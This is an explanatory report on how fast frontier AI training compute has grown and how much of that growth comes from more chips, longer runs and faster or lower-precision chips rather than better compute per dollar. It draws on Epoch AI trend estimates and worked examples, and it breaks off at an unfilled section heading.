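# Frontier AI training compute: how much of its growth is spending and how much is better technology

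## What training compute and technology improvement rates measure

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For the largest models, it has grown about four- to fivefold a year. People often compare this growth with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is a much slower pace. Researchers who study technological change make such comparisons using the technology improvement rate, which they have estimated for technologies as different as batteries, wind power and medical scanners. Both this rate and the growth of training compute are expressed as growth per year, but whether they can be meaningfully compared depends on what each one measures.

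### The arithmetic in a training run

Most current AI models are neural networks, in which layers of simple processing nodes pass numbers to one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model learns by working through examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between nodes (the "weights") to improve its performance. A training run repeats this over a very large dataset, often for months on thousands of chips at once.

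Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, named after the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part. The total depends slightly on how operations are counted. *Estimation*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI to its database of notable models, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP because chip makers usually state speeds that way. It also counts operations on 16-bit and 32-bit numbers equally, although chips perform the 16-bit ones faster.

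A FLOP is an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. The word "compute" can mean the total amount, the speed, or the chips themselves. The petaFLOP-day, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, is an amount despite its name. It is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^20 FLOP.

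Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, write the total for a training run as a product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × running time

The peak is the maximum speed on the maker's datasheet. It depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number, and going from 16 bits to 8 typically doubles the peak. Utilization is the share of the peak that a run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. Newer hardware does not guarantee higher utilization. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives 21% in steady running on Nvidia chips with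 a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, and 18% when the slow periods after each restart are included.

*EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a fairly small language model, reports enough to check the formula. The main stage of training took about 235,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, spread over roughly 23 days, at 21% utilization. The A100's peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, according to the datasheet values in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026). Multiplying 235,000 hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, 312 trillion FLOP/s and 0.21 gives 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The developers' total is 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which includes some much shorter later stages.

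### Figures of merit

Technology improvement rates are based on a different kind of quantity, a figure of merit, which measures what a technology does for its user, normally per unit of something the user gives up for it. The economist William Nordhaus used light as an example in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* because illumination has stayed the same service while candles gave way to gas and gas to electric bulbs. People pay money for light, so the figure of merit is the amount of light per pound or dollar spent.

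Economic historians have tracked the price of light in the United Kingdom over seven centuries. They measure light in lumen-hours, and a million lumen-hours is about what a 60-watt incandescent bulb gives off in 1,250 hours. According to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, that much light cost about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, in 2000 prices, so the amount of light a pound could buy rose about 16,000-fold. The price depends on the fuel, the lamp and how efficiently the lamp turns fuel into light, so an improvement in any of them lowers it. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* separates two of these factors. Between 1300 and 2000, energy became ten times cheaper and lighting became nearly 1,400 times more efficient.

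Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, generalise the idea with performance metrics that divide the output users care about by a constrained resource such as cost, volume or mass. The improvement rate is how fast the metric's logarithm rises. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, call such a metric "intensive", a term from physics for a property, like temperature, that stays the same when two identical objects are put side by side. Light per pound spent behaves this way, because two identical lamps give twice the light of one and cost twice as much.

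### Better units and more units

A country's total use of light behaves differently. Fouquet and Pearson (2006), in *Seven centuries of energy services*, found that a given amount of light in the United Kingdom cost less than a three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, while total consumption was 25,000 times higher. A factor of up to eight in that increase came from a larger, richer population spending more on light, rather than from better lamps or cheaper fuel. Growth of this kind, from using more units or using them for longer, is scale-up.

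Total computer performance can grow without any improvement in performance per dollar. In *Performance Measures for Computers*, Triplett (2005) imagines an economy that makes three UNIVAC computers in 1952, at $400,000 each, and ten of a new model in 1955, at $600,000 each. Suppose the new model has 1.5 times the performance of the old one. Total performance rises fivefold, from 3 units to 15, with a factor of 3.3 from making more machines and a factor of 1.5 from making faster ones. But each machine also costs 1.5 times as much, so performance per dollar stays the same, and spending also rises fivefold, from $1.2 million to $6 million. (Triplett also weights the extra performance by what buyers will pay for it, which this simple count leaves out.) If the new model instead has 1.8 times the performance, total performance rises sixfold and performance per dollar rises by 20%.

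How much computers improved depends on the unit of measurement. In the first case, the gain is 50% per machine and zero per dollar.

The four factors of training compute can be sorted the same way. The number of chips and the running time are scale-up, because a developer who rents twice as many of the same chip, or runs them for twice as long, doubles the total without any change in what a chip can do. Peak FLOP/s describes the chip itself, but a chip that is faster and proportionately more expensive provides no more compute per dollar, as in the UNIVAC example. Utilization is harder to classify. It reflects how well engineers keep the chips busy, so raising it is an improvement in method, but it cannot go above 100%. A developer who starts at 21% can therefore gain a factor of less than five from it in total.

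### Converting and combining growth rates

Sources state growth in several ways, all of which can be calculated from the growth factor g, the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. Percentage growth is 100 × (g − 1). The log slope is the natural logarithm of g, and the doubling time in years is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the log slope. Some sources use orders of magnitude per year, which is the base-10 logarithm of g.

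| Growth factor per year | Percentage growth | Log slope | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10× | 10% | 0.10 | 7.3 years | 0.04 |
| 1.41× | 41% | 0.35 | 2 years | 0.15 |
| 2× | 100% | 0.69 | 12 months | 0.30 |
| 4× | 300% | 1.39 | 6.0 months | 0.60 |
| 5× | 400% | 1.61 | 5.2 months | 0.70 |

Fivefold growth is a 400% increase, not 500%, because the percentage counts only what was added to the original amount. Researchers on technological change, such as Basnet and Magee, sometimes quote the log slope itself as a percentage. The two conventions give similar figures for slowly improving technologies (a slope of 0.10 is 10.5% growth), but for fivefold growth the log slope is 161% and the actual increase is 400%.

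Log slopes are useful for dividing growth among its causes because when quantities multiply, their logarithms add. Suppose a developer triples its number of chips each year and the chips also become 1.5 times as fast. At constant utilization, total speed grows 4.5-fold each year. The log slopes of 1.10 and 0.41 add up to the total's log slope of about 1.50, whereas the percentage increases of 200% and 50% do not add up to the total increase of 350%. This makes it meaningful to attribute 27% of the growth to faster chips, because 0.41 is 27% of 1.50.

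The same method works for the gap between two training runs, such as those of EngGPT2 and Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips at around 40% utilization. Erben and colleagues estimate the total compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by counting the operations that the model's design requires, and they give the H100's peak as close to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s. If all the chips ran throughout, training would have taken about 67 days.

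| | EngGPT2 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (EngGPT2: average over the run) | 426 | 16,384 | 38.5 | 3.65 |
| Peak per chip, trillion FLOP/s | 312 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| Utilization | 21% | 40% | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| Running time, days | 23 | 67 | 2.9 | 1.07 |
| Training compute, FLOP | 5.5 × 10^22 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 690 | 6.53 |

The ratios multiply to the total and their logarithms add to it, apart from rounding. Llama's run was about 690 times larger, and the faster chip accounts for 1.16 of the total logarithm of 6.53, or 18%. This is a difference between two projects, not a trend, and the smaller model is the later one, but a growth rate can be broken down in the same way.

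### Whether the growth rate is an improvement rate

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 version) reports that the training compute of frontier language models, those among the largest at their release, has grown 5× a year since 2020. The range of 4–5× a year comes from a May 2024 Epoch AI article by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists among its references. In natural logarithms, the range is 1.39 to 1.61 a year.

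Training compute is the total work done by every chip in a cluster over the whole training run, so adding chips raises it just as improving them does. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on one chip, which doesn't change when a developer buys more chips. The two are often compared. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* sets the growth of training compute against an extrapolation of Moore's law, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the doubling of frontier compute at roughly four times the speed at which transistors doubled during their long boom. The arithmetic is correct, since the doubling times are six months and two years, but the faster rate includes growth from using more chips.

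The distinction between better technology and higher spending matters because people use improvement rates to make predictions. *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure* (2016) argues that a technology which improves much faster than its competitor will almost always eventually dominate the market, since improvement rates stay fairly steady over time. That reasoning requires a rate at which users get more for the same money, mass or space. Spending may also grow at a steady rate for years, but for other reasons, and that growth stops when the money runs out.

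Technology improvement rates, such as the growth in light per pound, measure gains that would have reached even a household whose lighting budget never grew. The corresponding figure for AI is the rate at which training compute would have risen for a developer whose budget stayed fixed. The 4–5× a year growth in training compute is a different kind of quantity because it also includes increased spending.

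## Measuring how fast frontier training compute grows

Epoch AI arrived at 4–5× a year in May 2024 by fitting trends to several groups of models and choosing a range that described most of the recent ones. For each fit, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and found the straight line closest to the points, whose slope is called the log slope. The results ranged from about 3× to more than 9× a year because the researchers varied the group of models, the start date, the treatment of unusual cases and the shape of the line.

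### Which models count

The broadest group consists of "notable" models. A model is notable if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a well-known benchmark, it has historical importance or many people use it. The 2024 study had compute estimates for 333 such models released since 2010, up from 98 in a 2022 study, and found that their training compute grew 4.1× a year. But many notable models are tiny. A later list from Epoch AI includes Swift, a drone-racing system from 2023 that took about 5 × 10^16 FLOP to train. OpenAI's GPT-4, from the same year, took about 400 million times as much.

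Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest at its release, and found that the compute of these models grew 5.3× a year. Every cutoff from five to twenty gives a similar rate, between 5.15× and 5.44×. Changing the type of cutoff makes a larger difference. Epoch AI's 2022 definition, which selected models well above the average for a two-year window, gives only 3.7× a year on the 2024 data.

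Training compute for notable language models grew much faster, at 9.5× a year from June 2017. That month, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Much of this growth came from language models catching up with the largest systems in other fields, which they did around mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. Training compute for the ten largest language models has since grown about 5× a year.

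All the periods in this table of the study's results end in May 2024.

| Models | Start | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, all fields | 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest, after a slowdown | 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
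| OpenAI's largest | August 2017 | 5.3× | 2.5–10.2× |
| Google DeepMind's largest | July 2012 | 4.9× | 3.8–6.1× |
| Meta's largest | July 2015 | 7.1× | 4.8–10.1× |

The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the same models, refitting the line each time and recording how much the slope moved. The intervals therefore reflect the uncertainty from having few models, but not the effect of choosing a different group or period. For example, the interval for the ten largest models since 2010 is 4.9–5.7×, which excludes the 4.2× found for the same kind of model after 2018.

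Growth estimates are very uncertain when they cover few models or a short period. Counting only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models gives growth of 10.9× a year, with an interval from 4× to 63×. For notable models released after February 2022, the estimate is 4.4× a year, but the rate could be anywhere from 1.5× to 11.8×.

### The slowdown around 2018

A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth at a constant rate. The researchers also tried a broken exponential, which is two straight lines that meet at whichever date gives the best fit. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the researchers compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. Adding the break worsened the score by 6 points for notable models but improved it by 21 points for the ten largest, where the broken exponential also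 scored better than the single line in every resampled dataset.

The break falls in 2018, or more cautiously between late 2016 and mid-2019, and compute grows 4.2× a year after it. If the two fitted lines don't have to meet at the break, the later rate rises to 4.8×. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, at around 10^22 FLOP.

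The 4.2× figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind systems that played the board game Go. Most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, and they used far more compute than other models of the period, according to the 2024 study's estimates. Because they fall close to the break, including them raises the end of the first trend line and the start of the second, which makes growth look faster before the break and slower after it. With them included, the rate after the break drops to 3.3× a year (2.8–4.1×).

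This dispute may no longer matter. Epoch AI's later list, which covers 428 notable models up to September 2025, gives much lower figures for both systems: 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10^20 for AlphaGo Master. By these figures, AlphaGo Zero was only the fifth-largest notable model at its release, and a Google translation system had used ten times as much compute a year earlier. Across all 428 models, training compute grew 4.7× a year (4.3–5.2×), although the headline above the analysis gives 4.4×.

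### Extrapolating from GPT-3

As a check, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3, which came out in May 2020 and took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It calculated how much training compute the largest models should have used by the time GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra came out.

| | Predicted at 4× a year | Predicted at 5× a year | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
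| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

The agreement is good, but the test is not independent, because both models were in the data behind the 4–5× figure. The researchers repeated the test using only models released before GPT-3. In that data, training compute grew 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the ten largest. Those rates imply between about 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Gemini Ultra. Its estimated compute lies within that range, but the range is so wide that this is weak support.

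The same calculation can now extend to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating from GPT-3 to that date gives 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP at 4× a year and 1.2 × 10^27 at 5×. Growth between the two models works out to 4.2× a year. GPT-3 is a high starting point, though, since it used nearly three times as much compute as any earlier language model on the 428-model list.

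Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate of 5× a year follows the five largest language models since 2020, so it doesn't depend on a single starting model. The 90% interval is 4–6× a year, which compounds over six years to between 4,100-fold and 47,000-fold growth. The dashboard gives the total increase along the trend as roughly 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at 5× a year. The trend line therefore seems to run from early 2020 to late 2025 and probably reflects few models from 2026.

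### Estimating compute that developers keep secret

Training compute is easy to estimate when a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text used to train it. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the total is about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

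Developers of the largest models now often publish neither number, and outsiders have to infer them. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, describes one such estimate in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). It concerns Claude Opus 4.x, a series of models from the AI company Anthropic. The profit margin on running a model gives an idea of what each token costs to produce, and therefore of how many weights the model uses per token. Nesov settled on 650 billion. For the amount of training text, Nesov assumed 120 tokens per weight, as the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of compute. The result was:

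6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, after Anthropic released new information, Nesov revised the guess to 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter as much. These modest changes had a large effect because, for a given number of tokens per weight, compute grows with the square of the number of weights. To match the new estimate, Nesov now assumes half as many chips, running at half the speed because they use 16-bit numbers.

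Remarks by developers can narrow the range. Willison (2025) quotes a note by the academic Ethan Mollick saying that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip and 40% utilization, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list gives 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $46 million on the same assumptions and is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement.

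### Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that achieve more with the same compute.

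Language models first learn to predict text, which is called pretraining. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, they attempt tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Kaplan says this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The 10^26 limit appears to cover both stages, which backslashN reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on the social network X. If it covered only pretraining, the full total could be much higher. Epoch AI's estimates also include reinforcement learning in at least one case. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model by applying reinforcement learning to its V3 model, and Epoch AI's list gives 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and 3.4 × 10^24 for V3.

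The statement gives only an upper limit on training compute, and it applies to only most of the year's models. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

### How estimation errors change the growth rate

If every estimate of training compute is four times too high, the measured growth rate doesn't change, because the trend line on a log scale moves up but keeps the same slope. Errors affect the growth rate only if they differ between early and late models.

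Suppose an analyst estimates the training compute of one frontier model for each year from 2020 to 2026, and the estimates grow exactly 5× a year. The analyst then learns that some of the estimates were four times too high, as in Nesov's revision, and divides those by four.

| Estimates that were four times too high | Growth rate after correction |
|---|---|
| All seven | 5.0× |
| 2020 only | 5.8× |
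| 2023 only | 5.0× |
| 2026 only | 4.3× |
| 2025 and 2026 | 3.9× |

The further a point is from the middle year, 2023, the more it affects the slope. In the last row, the two bad estimates are 2 and 3 years away, and the squares of all seven distances add up to 28. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the log slope falls by 1.39 × (2 + 3) / 28 = 0.25, from 1.61 to 1.36. Two bad estimates at the end of the period can therefore lower the measured rate from 5× to 3.9× a year, just below the 4–6× interval.

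Epoch AI assumes that its estimates are not too high or too low on average. Kaplan's remark is evidence against this for recent Claude models, but it does not directly affect the top of the list. Grok 4, Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 are the only models of the 428 above 10^26 FLOP, and none of them is Anthropic's. If the estimates for other companies' models are sound, lowering the figures for Claude would mostly change which models rank just below these three.

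Outsiders may have made similar mistakes about other secretive developers. Ranking models by estimated compute adds to the problem, because an overestimated model is more likely to make the top five than an underestimated one. This raises the estimated frontier every year, but by more in years when the estimates are less certain. Since GPT-3's size and training data are public and those of many later models are not, the effect probably makes growth since 2020 look somewhat faster than it was, though by an unknown amount.

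### Large models, capable models and total compute

The model with the most training compute is not always the most capable. Radar Digital reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, while o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 149. Yet GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Test conditions varied, so small differences in score may not mean much, but the improvement from one Sonnet model to the next must have come largely from something other than better pretraining.

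A trend line through the most capable models could therefore be flatter than one through the largest. A model released in mid-2026 with 10^26 FLOP of training compute would mean growth of only 2.6× a year since GPT-3, and some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. The 5× figure describes the largest training runs, and the best models available to users may have improved without a matching increase in compute.

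Training compute also covers only the run that produced a model, and leaves out experiments, abandoned runs and serving customers. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at the $2 an hour assumed above. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A company's research compute can therefore grow quickly even if its largest training run stays the same size. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute between uses.

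## Splitting the growth into more chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, the length of the run, the speed of each chip and utilization. Epoch AI split the growth in compute among these four factors for frontier models released since 2018. More chips contributed most, followed by longer runs and then faster chips, while utilization contributed very little.

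### The three main growth rates

The researchers took the models that were among the ten largest when released and dropped any made by further training an existing model, which left 63. They then fitted a trend line to each factor, as they had done for total compute. Each factor's share of the growth is its log slope divided by the sum of all three log slopes.

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Log slope | Share |
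|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per run | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 0.52 | 41% |
| Running time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 0.43 | 33% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 0.34 | 27% |
| All three multiplied | 3.6× | | 1.29 | 100% |

The shares add to 101% because of rounding. Over six years, the rates in the table compound to 23 times as many chips, each 8 times as fast, in runs 13 times as long. If a run lasted a week at the start, a run six years later would last three months. More chips and longer runs are scale-up, and together they make up 73% of the growth.

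The intervals, like those for total compute, come from bootstrap resampling. The researchers drew 500 samples, in which some models appeared several times and others not at all, and recalculated the shares for each one. The table gives the median growth rates and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. This is an 80% interval, so it is narrower than the 90% intervals usually quoted for total compute.

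Chip speed has the tightest interval, probably because most large developers in a given year use the same few chips, while the number of chips varies a lot between developers. Its share of the growth is less certain than its growth rate, because the share also depends on the other two factors. If chip speed grows 1.41× a year, faster chips account for 22% of the growth when the other two factors are both at the top of their intervals, and 32% when both are at the bottom.

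Chip speed jumps when a new generation arrives and stays flat in between, so a straight line may not describe it well. Epoch AI therefore also fitted a series of steps. The average yearly growth from the first step to the last did not differ significantly from the slope of the line.

### Why the factors don't multiply to the measured total

The three rates multiply to 3.6×, but total training compute for these models grew 4.17× a year (3.74–4.62×). The figures differ because developers often disclose some details of a run but not others, so each growth rate is estimated from a different subset of the 63 models.

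With complete data, the log slopes of the factors would add up exactly to the log slope of their product. A made-up example with three models shows how a single missing value makes the two differ.

| Release | Chips | Days | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 |
| 2022 | 2,000 | 120 | 240,000 |
| 2024 | 16,000 | 120 | 1,920,000 |

Chip-days grow 2.8× a year, the product of 2.0× for chips and 1.4× for days. If the last developer keeps its number of chips secret, the trend in chips has to come from the first two models alone. That trend is only 1.4× a year, so chip-days appear to grow 2.0× a year. An analyst might still calculate the correct total compute from other information, such as the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on.

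To check whether missing data explained the real gap, Epoch AI took only the models with data on all three factors, multiplied the factors for each model and fitted a line to the results. This product grew 4.27× a year (3.58–4.93×), which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17×. The check is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI calculates some models' training compute from their hardware details, so the two figures are bound to agree for those models.

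If the shares are calculated from the measured growth of 4.17× (a log slope of 1.43), faster chips account for 24% of the growth rather than 27%, and about 9% is unexplained.

### Utilization

Only 22 of the models had utilization estimates. Among them, utilization grew 1.1× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.0× (no growth) to 1.2×. If included as a fourth factor, it would account for 7% of the growth, with a range of 0% to 12%. Epoch AI left it out of the main results because the data were poor and the effect small.

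For models with complete data, the product is 4.27× without utilization. Utilization is therefore not needed to explain the gap between 3.6× and 4.2×, although including it would narrow the gap (3.6 × 1.1 is about 4.0).

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) assumes almost no trend in utilization. It estimates how long developers trained the models in Epoch AI's database, and where it has to infer this from chip performance, it uses a nearly constant 27% of peak. Using a higher ratio shortened the estimated runs by 16.5% on average, and using a lower one lengthened them by 10.2%. Both changes are small compared with a 13-fold increase in running time.

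### How much the shares depend on the data

Epoch AI repeated the analysis with the five and the fifteen largest models at each date. The growth rates stayed similar, but using more chips accounted for 48% of the growth in the top five, compared with 40% in the top ten. (The 40% is the median across the bootstrap samples, so it differs slightly from the 41% above.) The very largest runs seem to have relied even more on big clusters, although the difference was not statistically significant.

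Starting in 2017 or 2019 instead of 2018 also changed little, except that chip speed grew 1.6× a year with a 2017 start. If the other two rates stayed the same, that would raise faster chips' share of the growth from 27% to 33%.

Running time may have grown more slowly in recent language models. A separate Epoch AI analysis of 38 language models that were among the five largest at their release found that it has grown 1.4× a year since 2020 (1.3–1.5×). Total compute for the largest language models has nevertheless grown about 5× a year over roughly the same period. If chips still improved by 1.41× a year, they would account for 21% of that growth. Running time cannot keep growing at this rate for long, because very long runs stop being worthwhile.

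*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied machines instead of models, covering 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest for AI when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. Total speed with 16-bit numbers grew 2.5× a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× a year. The leading systems at either end of the period show the same even split. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, had 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips. xAI's Colossus has 200,000 chips, seven times as many, and each is about eight times as fast.

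Epoch AI's rates for the same two factors multiply to 2.4×, so the two studies nearly agree on how fast clusters grew but disagree on why. Combining the supercomputer rates with Epoch AI's 1.53× for running time would give faster chips a 34% share. I would not treat either share as exact, and Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Depending on the data, faster chips account for about a fifth to a third of the growth in training compute.

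### Numerical precision

A new chip may be faster than its predecessor because it is larger, costs more or uses lower-precision numbers, so the 1.41× annual growth in speed per chip cannot be taken directly as the rate of technological improvement.

The last of these can change the figures enormously. Smith (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, lists several peak speeds for the same Nvidia H100 chip:

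| Number format | Peak, trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, general-purpose circuits | 67 |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format), tensor cores | 495 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 990 |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,980 |

Much of the first jump comes from tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. After that, the speed doubles with each step to a shorter format. Across AI chips in general, Epoch AI found that 16-bit calculation on tensor cores was about 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit calculation. It credits tensor cores and shorter formats with about half of the improvement in chip performance since they were introduced.

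Changes in number format probably account for much less than half of the 1.41×. When a paper or its code reveals the format used in training, Epoch AI uses the chip's peak performance for that format. Otherwise, it assumes 16 bits for any chip with suitable tensor cores. The V100, which has them, came out in 2017, so most models since 2018 probably enter the analysis at 16 bits. The 1.41× is also close to the 1.38× a year that Pilz and colleagues cite for AI chips generally at a fixed 16-bit format. The switch from 32 bits may explain the faster growth from 2017 onwards, although Epoch AI does not say so.

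The next switch, to 8-bit training, is harder to track. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) projects that it could be standard by around 2028, but Epoch AI could identify the number format for only 272 of 837 models. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* mentions reports that Meta already used 8-bit numbers for Llama 4 and Cohere for Command A. If a developer uses 8-bit numbers without disclosing it, the default assumption of 16 bits understates the speed of its chips by half.

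Newer chips also improve at different rates in different number formats. According to Nvidia's specifications, its Rubin chip has 1.8 times the peak speed of the earlier B200 at 16 bits, but 3.9 times the peak speed for training at 4 bits. The B300, released between them, is 1.5 times as fast as the B200 at 4 bits and no faster at 16. Analysts can adjust for the format by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits, as Epoch AI does in its chip price data, which gives the H100 the same result at 8 bits as at 16. Epoch AI's chip sales data instead count 8-bit operations, so growth in that series is not directly comparable with growth in 16-bit speed.

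Using numbers with fewer bits should count as better technology if the trained models are as good, because the developer then gets more for the same money. Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in the answer, presents 8-bit and 4-bit training as a way to gain speed without losing accuracy. But few bits are left to remove. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* concludes that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025, so past growth from this source is a poor guide to the future.

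### Two generations compared

Most AI chips have no single list price, but Nvidia announced prices for complete systems containing eight V100s in 2017 and eight A100s in 2020. Engadget's *NVIDIA's first Volta-powered GPU sits in a $149k supercomputer* (2017) gives the price and speed of the V100 system, and NVIDIA's *Training, Inference, Data Analytics Unified on One Platform* (2020) gives the starting price of the A100 system. The V100's transistor count and power come from Feldman's *NVIDIA Raises Performance Bar with Volta GPU* (2017), and the A100's specifications come from Smith.

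| | V100 (May 2017) | A100 (May 2020) | Ratio | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak of eight chips, trillion FLOP/s | 960 | 2,496 | 2.6 | 1.38× |
| List price of the system | $149,000 | $199,000 | 1.3 | 1.10× |
| Peak FLOP/s per dollar | 6.4 billion | 12.5 billion | 1.9 | 1.25× |
| Transistors per chip, billion | 21.1 | 54.2 | 2.6 | 1.37× |
| Power per chip, watts | 300 | 400 | 1.3 | 1.10× |

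The newer system is 2.6 times as fast but costs a third more, so each dollar buys 1.9 times as much speed. In logarithms, the higher price offsets 30% of the gain. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, and they include processors, storage and networking as well as the AI chips. Large customers pay less than list price. Pilz and colleagues assume an average discount of 15% on hardware and cite a report implying that Oak Ridge got the chips for Summit at close to half price.

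Comparing the chips in different number formats can give a much larger ratio. The A100's 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits is 21 times the V100's 15 trillion at 32 bits. Launch figures can also mislead when the number of bits is the same. DatacenterDynamics gives the A100 system's 16-bit speed as five petaflops, or 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, twice the figure in the table. That speed requires "sparse" calculation, in which the chip skips zeros, and ordinary training does not use this method.

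Between the V100 and the A100, transistor count grew about as much as speed. The maker had moved to a finer manufacturing process, which fits more transistors into the same area. The gain from the H100 to the B200 came mostly from using more silicon. The 16-bit peak rose 2.3-fold, from 990 to 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, but the B200 has two pieces of silicon of about 800 square millimetres each, while the H100 has one. Per piece, the B200 is only 14% faster. (Tom's Hardware gives 25%, which matches the fastest version of the chip.) Power also rose, from 700 to 1,000 watts.

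Nvidia didn't announce a price for the B200 at launch, but rental rates give some indication of whether it also provides more compute per dollar. SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H100* lists hourly rates of $2.07 for a B200 and $1.55 for an H100, a difference of 34%. At those rates, the B200 provides 1.7 times as much peak compute per dollar, even though each piece of silicon is hardly faster than before.

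## Splitting the growth into higher spending and more computation per dollar

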